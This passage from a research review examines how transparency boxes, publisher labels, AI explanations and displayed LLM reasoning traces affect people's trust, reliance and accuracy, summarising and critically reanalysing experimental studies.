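What researchers asked people to rate also matters. Some asked about the article, some about the reporter and some about the organization, using words from "accurate" to "transparent". The gains that Curry and Stroud found, and those at USA Today and the Tennessean, were in ratings of the organization. But Henke and colleagues also measured the source's credibility and found no effect, so this difference can't explain all the disagreement. With many ratings and modest effects, some results would be statistically significant even if openness did very little.

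All of these experiments are also brief. Latvala points out that they measure reactions to one or two articles and cannot detect trust that builds over years. Transparency might still increase trust in the long term, but there is little evidence that it does.

A more basic limitation is that nearly all of these researchers used ordinary news stories and did not vary whether the stories were true. Their results therefore concern trust in reasonably sound articles, not readers' ability to tell true stories from false ones. The same box on a hoax site might raise trust just as much.

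### When the box contains bad news

Keith Norambuena and colleagues tested boxes that gave readers reasons for doubt. Everyone read the same story about a concert venue that required proof of Covid-19 vaccination. Professional journalists had edited it to look like poor reporting. One box listed the basic facts a news story should contain, such as who, when and where, and marked the missing ones in red. Another described the author, who covered politics rather than health or music and had written for biased outlets. The website presented both boxes as the work of an algorithm rather than the news outlet, so readers were not asked to trust an outlet's account of itself.

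These boxes had a much larger effect than the reassuring ones. Among 325 American adults, average credibility on a five-point scale was 3.41 without a box, 2.75 with the box about missing facts, 2.54 with the box about the author and 2.75 with both. An experiment with 68 students produced a similar pattern. The effect on adults is somewhat overstated, because the researchers removed 77 people who had not opened the boxes and whose average rating, 3.36, was close to that of the group without a box. If all 77 were in the groups with boxes, restoring them would shrink the average drop from about 0.73 points to about 0.57.

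The story was true, as Keith Norambuena and colleagues acknowledge, so the boxes made people doubt accurate news. Part of that response was still reasonable, because the credibility score averages ratings of how fair, complete, accurate and trustworthy the article was, and the article was incomplete. A reader who lowered only the completeness rating would have judged it well. The averages don't show how many people did this and how many also concluded that the events had not happened. The experiment had no false story for comparison, so it can't show whether the boxes helped readers tell true stories from false ones or just made them more suspicious. It does show that readers who open a box and find criticism respond strongly to it.

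### Publisher names on true and false news

In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false and, independently, either carried the BBC News logo and a link or named no source. The true and false versions could be very similar. One false message predicted that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version put the drop at 0.1 to 0.2°C. Participants rated the message from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

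| Message | No source | BBC News | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.84 | 2.01 | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.29) |
| False | 1.65 | 1.89 | +0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Gap between true and false | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.07 (−0.24 to 0.11) |

The averages in the first two rows are from Vaccari and colleagues, and the gaps and intervals are calculated from their unrounded figures. The BBC's name raised belief in both true and false messages. Vaccari and colleagues had predicted a larger increase for the false ones, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. They also write that the label disrupted people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. The gap in belief between true and false messages narrowed slightly, but the interval also includes a modest widening, so the evidence better supports a general rise in belief than a loss of that ability.

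The effects were also small in absolute terms. A rating of 2 meant "not sure", so even true messages with the BBC's name left the average reader undecided. The name also made people less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information. On a similar scale from 0 to 4, that likelihood fell from 1.79 to 1.49 for true messages and from 1.78 to 1.61 for false ones. People were about as likely to say they would look the claim up online with the name as without it.

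In this experiment, the BBC's name appeared equally often on true and false messages, so it gave no evidence of whether a message was true. Participants who trusted the name were applying a rule that is sensible outside the laboratory, where a message that really comes from BBC News is much more likely to be true than an anonymous one. Forgers exploit the same rule. In 2018, a video in BBC colours about a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread so widely on WhatsApp that the BBC had to issue a clarification.

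Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, found that making a headline's real publisher more visible had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headline was, whether it was true or false. They showed 562 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines that had circulated on social media. One group saw no publisher, one saw the publisher's web address in small grey text, as on Facebook at the time, and one also saw a large banner with the publisher's logo. In a second experiment with 1,845 people, they compared the grey text with the banner and again found no effect on either kind of headline.

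Dias and colleagues argue that people could usually guess from a headline what they would learn from the publisher's name. In a follow-up survey, trust in a publisher correlated at 0.73 with how accurate its headline seemed to people who didn't know where it came from. Across a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 publishers, the correlation was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. Fake-news sites tended to publish headlines that looked fake. If so, naming the publisher should change people's judgments only when their trust in it conflicts with how plausible the headline seems, and an experiment with 2,007 people confirmed this. Naming a distrusted publisher made plausible headlines seem less accurate, and naming a trusted one made implausible headlines seem more accurate.

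Naming distrusted publishers could make readers' judgements worse. Dias and colleagues checked the 120 headlines from distrusted sites that people had found plausible. Of these, 65 were true, 34 contained some falsehood, and 21 could not be settled. They conclude that naming the publishers of these headlines would have reduced people's ability to tell true from false. Strictly, an equal drop in belief for true and false headlines would be an acceptance shift, not a loss of discrimination. But about two thirds of the headlines with a clear verdict were true, so a 10-point drop would still lower accuracy by about three points.

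In *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, Aslett, Godel and colleagues used newer and more popular stories to test the effect of showing source names. Each participant judged three articles within about two days of publication, before fact-checks would normally appear, and the researchers compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. Participants saw either the headline and opening lines or the whole article, and some in each group also saw the article's source.

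Source names moved belief in the expected direction. When people could read the whole article on the outlet's own website, the share who rated articles from low-quality outlets as true was 7 percentage points lower than when they read the same text without a source. For mainstream outlets, the share was 4.3 points higher. When people saw only the headline and opening lines, the outlet's name lowered belief in low-quality outlets' articles by 6 points and had no reliable effect on belief in mainstream ones. Aslett and colleagues suggest that readers learn more from a website's design and advertisements than from a logo, which may explain why studies using only names and logos found no effect.

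The effect on accuracy is less impressive. These figures pool true and false articles:

| What people saw | Without source | With source |
|---|---|---|
| Headline and opening lines | 50.6% correct | 53.5% correct |
| Full article | about 59.6% correct | about 59.4% correct |

The bottom row adds Aslett and colleagues' estimated gains from the full text to the figures above it. Reading the article improved judgement by 6 to 9 points. Knowing the source added about 3 points for people who saw only the headline and apparently nothing for those who read the whole article, even though the source's name had changed what they believed. A possible reason is that low-quality outlets publish many true stories, as Dias and colleagues' fact-checking showed, so distrusting everything they publish corrects some mistakes and creates others.

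### Searching for more evidence

Many media literacy guides recommend looking for independent evidence, which is a much bigger step than reading the name of a source. In a second experiment, Aslett and colleagues gave all participants the full article and its source, and encouraged half of them to search online before judging it. The share who rated true articles as true rose by 7.1 percentage points, from about 56% to 63%. The share who rated false or misleading articles as true rose by 5.9 points, from about 30% to 36%.

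This is almost entirely a shift toward accepting articles as true. The d′ calculated from these shares, which measures how well people tell true articles from false ones, is 0.69 without encouragement to search and 0.71 with it. Searching did not measurably change the share of people who correctly called false articles false, so the additional believers seem to have come mostly from people who would otherwise have been undecided.

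Aslett and colleagues found that searching raised belief in false articles by 9 points among people whose politics matched the article and by 12 points among people whose politics opposed it. These results do not support one explanation they considered, that partisans were looking for evidence that suited them. They suggest instead, but did not test, that a search for a new false story tends to return other versions of the same story, because low-quality outlets copy each other and fact-checkers take time to respond. If this is right, the harm comes from the quality of the search results in the first days after publication, and a search for a claim that experts settled long ago might go much better.

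### What carries over to AI answers

The findings about attention probably apply to AI assistants too. News readers overlook explanations outside the main text and forget many of those they see, and users may do the same with reasoning in a panel they have to open. If so, an experiment that finds no effect from such a panel may reflect the panel's position more than its content. What news readers say about openness also differs from how they respond to it, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which AI users ask for more explanation.

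A reasoning trace is more like the full text of an article than a transparency box. A box describes how a newsroom works, often in terms that would suit any story, while a trace contains steps towards a particular answer, some of which may be visibly wrong. The gain from reading whole articles is therefore a hopeful sign for traces. But Aslett and colleagues list cues that readers may use in an article, such as grammatical errors, emotional language and quotations from outside experts, and these help when careful and careless writers produce different prose. A language model usually writes its right and wrong answers with the same grammar and tone, so readers have fewer cues of this kind.

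Publisher reputation helps readers judge news more than it helps them judge an AI assistant's answers. A reader who sees several news stories can use the outlets' names to decide which to believe, because the outlets have different records. All of an assistant's answers come under one brand, so the brand can't help a reader choose between them. The pages an assistant cites do come from different publishers, but a citation lends an answer the reputation of a publisher that didn't write it. If the cited page doesn't support the claim, the reader is in much the same position as someone who receives a false message with the BBC's logo.

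Accountability differs for a similar reason. A newspaper publishes a story under its own name where its subjects, rivals and lawyers can read it, and it can lose readers if the story is wrong. The BBC learned of the fake war video because millions of people might see it, and had its own reputation to protect when it responded. An assistant usually answers one person. The publisher it cites will probably never see the answer and so can't object if its name is used misleadingly, which means the person who asked has to check the source.

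## What earlier research on explanations found

People accepted empty reasons for a request in an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1978 with Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copying machine.

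When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed whether they were given no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when given the real one. People seem to have responded to the form of a reason when the favour was small, and to its content when the favour was larger. The groups were small, though. The well-known gap for small favours comes from 9 of 15 people agreeing without a reason and 14 of 15 agreeing with the empty one.

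Malin Eiband, Daniel Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea with software. Thirty people in a laboratory used a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. People reported similar levels of trust with empty and real explanations. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of almost a full standard deviation, so it can't establish that the two kinds of explanation work equally well. The study also measured reported trust and didn't test whether people accepted bad recommendations.

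### Why an explanation feels convincing

Most explanations from AI systems have some content, but readers may respond to other things about them, such as how easy they are to take in, which is called processing fluency. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

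Christian Unkelbach (2007) later reversed this effect by first training people on statements where the easy-to-read ones tended to be false. People therefore seem to learn from experience what ease of reading indicates. Among human writers, it is probably a fair cue to accuracy, because someone who understands a subject can usually explain it more clearly than someone who is guessing. But a language model is usually fluent whether it is right or wrong, so readers who apply the same rule to it will trust both its right and wrong answers more.

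People also overestimate how well they understand things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how some of them worked. Afterwards people gave themselves lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People who read an AI system's explanation rarely have to explain it themselves, so they can recognise every term and follow every sentence without finding out whether they could have spotted a mistake.

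An explanation can be persuasive even when it adds no facts. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, studied how one person can change another's interpretation of objective information by proposing an explanation for it. These explanations systematically shifted beliefs, and the ones that fit the facts better were more persuasive. Fit is reasonable to look for, but a writer who already knows the facts can often make a false explanation fit them too.

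Explanations in prose have a similar advantage over technical ones. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Martens and colleagues had a language model turn two standard kinds of technical explanation into stories. One kind lists how much each input contributed to a prediction, and the other describes what would have to change for the prediction to be different. General users found the stories more convincing in 93% and 90% of cases respectively. The stories based on input contributions also tended to greatly improve people's objective understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

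### Explanations of AI advice before chatbots

Much of the earlier research on AI advice used classifiers, programs that sort a case into one of a few categories. A typical explanation highlighted influential words in a text or listed how much each attribute of a case had contributed to the result. Many of these studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all of them the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its recommendations.

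With an AI that accurate, accepting its predictions more often is enough to improve people's decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, concluded that something like this had happened with the hotel reviews, because the displays made people more likely to accept the AI's predictions whether or not they were correct.

Zhang and colleagues designed a task in which people and the AI would perform about equally well. Online workers saw eight facts about someone from the 1994 American census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gained five cents for a right guess and lost two for a wrong one. In the first experiment, with 72 people, some also saw the AI's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct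 8 times out of 10". This led them to trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate. One reason may be that people and the AI found the same cases hard, so people who rightly doubted the AI often had no better guess of their own.

The second experiment tested explanations that showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. These could have warned people about shaky predictions, in which no single fact would stand out, but they had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the AI at the right times. Such explanations convey uncertainty indirectly, since a reader has to weigh all eight contributions to learn roughly what one confidence score would have told them. The experiments were also small. The first had 72 participants, with nine people assigned to each of eight combinations of display and model.

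Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, recruiting 1,626 people and keeping about 100 in each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose items so that the AI was about as accurate as an average person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which for reviews was highlighted words or phrases.

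No method then available could generate reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote them. They condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, then wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at the same length. A modern language model does something similar when asked to defend an answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The 95% interval for the effect of highlighting, calculated from the rounded figures, runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that highlighting had no worthwhile benefit on this task. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews or logic questions either.

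This overall result combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out even when the AI is usually right. As an invented example, suppose people already accept 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and an explanation makes them slightly more willing to accept both. Acceptance of right advice might rise only to about 96%, while acceptance of wrong advice rises to about 44%. If the AI is right 84% of the time, the gain in accuracy is about 0.8 points and the loss about 0.6.

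The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people were 5% more accurate with an explanation than with its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes without help and relied on the AI less after noticing several. The effect of an explanation may therefore depend on how obvious the errors are, but the researchers offered this interpretation after seeing the results and did not test it.

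Participants valued explanations that did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of three tasks. The version they liked best used phrases picked by a human expert, and added evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw this version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions.

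Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found no clear benefit from adding explanations to an AI's output. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to this result.

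### Explanations that let people check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simple theory of these results: an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Highlighted words in a hotel review might show what influenced a classifier, but the person can't use them to verify that the review is fake.

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must take this on trust or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long search,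 but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. The antiderivative in R1's trace is also hard to find but easy to check.

In some cases, checking an explanation can confirm an answer but can't refute it. A route that stays between the walls proves that the maze has a solution, but if the route crosses a wall, the person learns only that this explanation fails and still has to solve the maze.

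Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 results from earlier studies, asking whether people with AI help had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and in all five, people with AI help did better than both. Among the other 24, they found 21 failures and three apparent successes, but in those three, people had done just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence.

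This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same researchers decided which explanations allowed verification and could already see how each study had turned out. Some of their decisions were not obvious. For example, they classed written arguments about questions on long documents as unverifiable in one study, but interactive arguments on a similar task as verifiable in another. It is also demanding to require that people given explanations outperform both the AI and unaided people. An explanation could help people reject more wrong answers and still fall short of this standard, particularly if the AI is much more accurate than they are.

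On this theory, an explanation can be useful even if it has nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer, because a route through a maze can be valid however the AI found it. Fok and Weld therefore call faithfulness largely irrelevant to decisions about individual answers. Jacovi and colleagues' requirement that a reader understand the true process applies better to answers that nobody can check, since knowing how the AI works may then be the only evidence available.

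### The cost of checking

A check that is possible may still be too much trouble. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. A simple version of the idea is that a person checks an answer when

(1 − p) × q × b > c

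Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, and q is the chance that a check would reveal an error. b is the benefit of catching an error, minus the effort of finding the right answer, and c is the effort of checking.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had several possible exits. A simulated AI predicted which exit was correct and, for some participants, highlighted a path to it. Someone guessing at random would agree with a wrong prediction 25% of the time, so only agreement above that level indicates overreliance. The researchers chose mazes because enlarging a maze makes the task harder, and showing a clear path makes the prediction easier to check.

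According to the formula, a path will matter most in large mazes. Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 90% of the time, that catching an error is worth 50 cents and that checking always reveals an error if there is one. Checking is then worth 5 cents on average. If solving a large maze feels like 20 cents' worth of effort and following a highlighted path feels like 2 cents' worth, the participant will check only when there is a path. In a small maze, where solving it also feels like 2 cents' worth, the participant will check either way and the path adds little.

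The results fitted this pattern across five studies with 731 people. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard but not when they were easy. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less, and people relied less on wrong predictions when a correct answer earned them more money. Because the researchers varied the effort required and the rewards themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of past studies. However, people could check an answer in this task by looking carefully at the path, which is rarely possible with a medical or legal question.

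The same reasoning helps explain the results for the beer and book reviews. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and highlighting words could hardly make it easier to judge whether a review was positive. Langer's result also fits, because people paid attention to the content of a reason only when more depended on it.

People have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the average benefit of a check in the maze example drops from 5 cents to 1 cent, so even a check that takes 2 cents' worth of effort is no longer worthwhile. A display would have to cut the effort of checking to a fifth just to restore the original balance. Skipping the check is reasonable if the person has correctly judged the effort of checking and the harm from an error, but someone who underestimates the harm from a rare error will check too little.

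### Written rationales in a real competition

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any recommendation, including ones nobody can verify. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested how such reasons affect people screening entries for MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social enterprises. The experiment used 48 submissions to a 2024 challenge on global health. The 228 screeners were 72 staff, judges and other people connected with MIT Solve, and 156 students and recent graduates.

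OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each submission on five criteria. Three were fairly factual, such as whether the team had at least a prototype. The other two, completeness and overall quality, were more subjective. GPT-4 was instructed to pass only submissions that clearly met the criterion, and it recommended passing 20 of the 48. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendations, recommendations alone, and recommendations with written rationales. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before giving a score, so the rationales were more like a reasoning trace than a post-hoc explanation.

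The screeners made 3,002 decisions and passed these shares of submissions:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

Recommendations alone had a large effect in every row. Adding a rationale made a clear difference only to subjective rejections, where the pass rate fell by another 11.5 points (p = 0.006). This is almost the reverse of what one would want, because the rationale had the most effect where screeners had the least to check it against. It changed little when they could look up the facts, such as whether a team had a prototype. Experts followed subjective rejections about as readily as students did.

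Following the AI more often would improve screening if its rejections were sound. Lane and colleagues checked the screeners' choices against ratings that other MIT Solve judges had separately given the same submissions. Without recommendations, the entries that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than those they rejected. The gap was 0.37 points with recommendations alone and 0.31 with rationales. For feasibility, the gaps were 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44 points respectively. Recommendations therefore helped screeners choose better entries, but adding rationales brought no measurable further improvement. The differences between the two AI conditions are no larger than about one standard error, and the standard errors are probably too low because all 3,002 decisions concern the same 48 submissions.

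In later versions of the research, rationales did not improve the quality of decisions, but the versions differ on whether rationales undid the benefit of the recommendations. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that screeners given AI recommendations did better than people without AI, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. A newer abstract, published by the research group TECHNIS for a November 2026 webinar, compares decisions with an independent expert benchmark and reports an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. It also reports that rationales led screeners to reject substantially more submissions that deserved to advance. The finding that rationales increased compliance without improving on bare recommendations is therefore firmer than the finding that they made screeners no better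 than people without AI.

The newer abstract attributes the failure to screeners reading persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. Decision times in the 2025 paper support this. A rationale ran to about 200 words, which takes most of a minute to read, and the screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each submission. Yet screeners who saw rationales took no longer to decide than those who didn't, so any time they spent on the rationale must have reduced the time they spent on the submission. The time limit may have made this worse, and screeners with more time might use the same text differently.

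### Recent results on accuracy and confidence

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, another recent experiment, supports the main finding. Explanations written by a language model did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy over the AI's prediction alone, however persuasive they were. The explanations also appeared to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, but a new experiment would need to confirm this.

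A study of physicians was more favourable to explanations. According to the health technology publication DHInsights, a language model's explanations did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses compared with the AI's prediction alone, but they did improve calibration, meaning that physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. That could matter a good deal in a clinic, where a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test or ask a colleague. An experiment that scores only the final answer leaves out those options.

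## How displayed reasoning changes what people accept

Most experiments on AI explanations used text that argued for an answer the AI had already given. Displayed reasoning reads as if the model is still working out the problem, sometimes with false starts and doubts. Readers might use the doubts to recognise unreliable answers, or they might just be impressed by the apparent effort. Researchers can test this by giving people the same advice with the reasoning shown or hidden.

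### Hiring with a fact the AI lacks

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could study ten past hiring decisions. For each candidate, they made a decision, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. After 20 candidates, participants also received a personality fit score for each of the next 20. This score affected the correct decision more than either education or experience, and the researchers told participants that the AI did not have it. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and received no feedback between rounds.

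Before each recommendation, one group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", a second saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three separate lines of reasoning that led to the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the personality score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
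| Gain in accuracy after receiving the score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often in both halves of the experiment, although the first-half increase with brief reasoning narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Extensive reasoning did not raise agreement measurably more than brief reasoning. The shifts are small, since even 4.4 percentage points is less than one decision in 20. Every group also relied on the AI less after receiving the personality score. The score still improved accuracy in the group with extensive reasoning by more than four fifths as much as in the group without reasoning, so "crowds out" in the paper's title is rather strong.

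Chen and colleagues use agreement with the AI to measure trust, but agreement measures reliance. It also includes cases where people had already reached the AI's answer themselves, and it does not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Whether the final decisions were worse

A group with a smaller gain in accuracy can still finish with higher accuracy if it started from a higher level. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning led to "modest accuracy gains" before people had the personality score, when the AI was the better judge. With extensive reasoning, final accuracy was lower only if people had started less than 3.2 points ahead, the difference between the gains of 18.2 and 15.0.

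The agreement figures help to limit how large the head start could have been. Each decision is a yes or a no, so agreeing with right advice makes a decision correct and agreeing with wrong advice makes it incorrect. Let *a* be the increase in right advice accepted and *b* the increase in wrong advice accepted, both as shares of all decisions. Then

change in agreement = *a* + *b*

change in accuracy = *a* − *b*

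In the first half, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points. If it did not also help people reject wrong advice, *b* was zero or more, and the head start was at most 2.0 points. In that case, final accuracy was 1.2 to 3.2 points lower with extensive reasoning than without it.

In the second half, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 4.4 points. Under the same equations and assumption, between 64% and 86% of the extra agreement was with wrong advice. This could still be an acceptance shift, because people who already accept most right advice have little room to accept more of it.

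These estimates depend heavily on the assumption about the first half. If reasoning had led people to reject wrong advice in an extra 0.6% of first-half decisions, final accuracy would have been equal with and without reasoning. The 3.2-point difference in gains is also uncertain, since its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5 points. The evidence that reasoning increased reliance on an AI that lacked an important fact is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made final decisions worse.

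Participants saw a rewritten version of Gemini's raw reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues used a prompt to turn the trace into three reasons for the final decision, written in the first person and as if "figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, their prompt ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". But some decisions were difficult. In the paper's example, two of the ten past candidates had identical scores for education and experience, and only one was hired. The sample reasoning does not mention this pair. The experiment therefore tested something like a commercial reasoning summary with the doubts removed, and a trace that included the conflict might have made people more cautious.

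### Law-school problems with and without reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 Americans ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants had to consult an AI model in a chat window at least once per problem but could then choose any answer. One group saw only the model's answer, a second saw a summary of its reasoning followed by the answer, and a third saw a full reasoning trace before the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right half the time. Before the experiment, they predicted that both kinds of reasoning would help people solve more problems.

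| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimates of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The fairest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because both used OpenAI's GPT-5. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points, but people solved almost the same number of problems. The 95% interval for that difference in problems solved is about −0.4 to +0.2, which rules out a large benefit or harm on this test.

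But similar scores don't show that people accepted the same answers. If the summary had raised acceptance of the model's right and wrong answers by five percentage points each, the average score would have risen by a quarter of a problem at most. The experiment could easily have missed a shift that small. The groups also answered different questions. After each problem, the summary group, unlike the answer-only group, rated how useful the reasoning was and how confident they were in the model's answer. Doing this ten times may have affected how much they said they trusted the AI.

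The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, a substantial difference, but the cause is unclear. GPT-5's full trace is not available, so the researchers used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. The two models were equally accurate on the chosen problems, but their styles and mistakes could differ. People could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have answered less well.

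The full-trace group also had to click a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people a chance to think before seeing the model's choice. That may be true, but it doesn't account for the change of model. In Palod and colleagues' smaller experiment, which used the same model's answers with every display, people judged more answers correctly with traces than without. These results don't establish that full traces make people perform worse.

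Participants' comments suggest why traces might not help. Fernandes and colleagues found that 35% of the full-trace group described using the model mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Someone who copied every answer would get five problems right, close to the full-trace group's average of 5.46. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's. One participant called the full traces "so incredibly long" that reading them properly would take too much time. Participants also had little financial reason to read them carefully, because the researchers offered a bonus for estimating their score correctly but not for solving more problems.

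### Overestimation and confidence

Overestimation is the number of problems people thought they had solved minus the number they solved. People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight, so the full-trace group overestimated the most because it solved fewer problems. People's estimates were also almost unrelated to their scores, with a correlation of about 0.1 or less in every group.

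After each problem, participants also rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence exceeded the percentage of right answers by 18.9 points in the answer-only group, 22.2 in the summary group and 26.5 in the full-trace group. Overconfident people might still be more confident when they are right, so Fernandes and colleagues also calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 59% in the answer-only and summary groups and 56% in the full-trace group. These differences were not statistically significant, so neither kind of reasoning detectably helped people recognise which of their own answers were right.

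The Brier score combines both aspects of confidence. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The average score was 0.289 for the answer alone, 0.296 for the summary and 0.342 for the full trace. Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, which is better than the average in every group.

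People who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their thinking overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.18), so these self-reports were not a reliable guide to how accurately they judged their scores either.

### The role of enjoyment

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether trust in the AI or enjoyment of using it explained why people overestimated their own performance. The enjoyment scale covered qualities such as interest, excitement and novelty. Both kinds of reasoning raised ratings of trust and enjoyment, but when the researchers included both ratings in the same statistical model, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. They infer that people enjoyed fluent, engaging reasoning and mistook that feeling for evidence that they were doing well.

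This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers randomly assigned which display people saw, but not how much they enjoyed the experience, and people may have enjoyed it more because they thought they were doing well. Trust and enjoyment were also strongly correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers left enjoyment out of the analysis, trust did help explain the full-trace group's overestimation.

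The estimated effect of summaries on overestimation through enjoyment is also small, at 0.066 standard deviations, or about 0.14 problems out of ten. The summary group estimated 0.15 more solved problems than the answer-only group, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The full-trace group enjoyed the experience just as much, yet its average estimate was no higher than the answer-only group's. Most of the overestimation was already present in the answer-only group, which saw no reasoning.

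### When explanations helped

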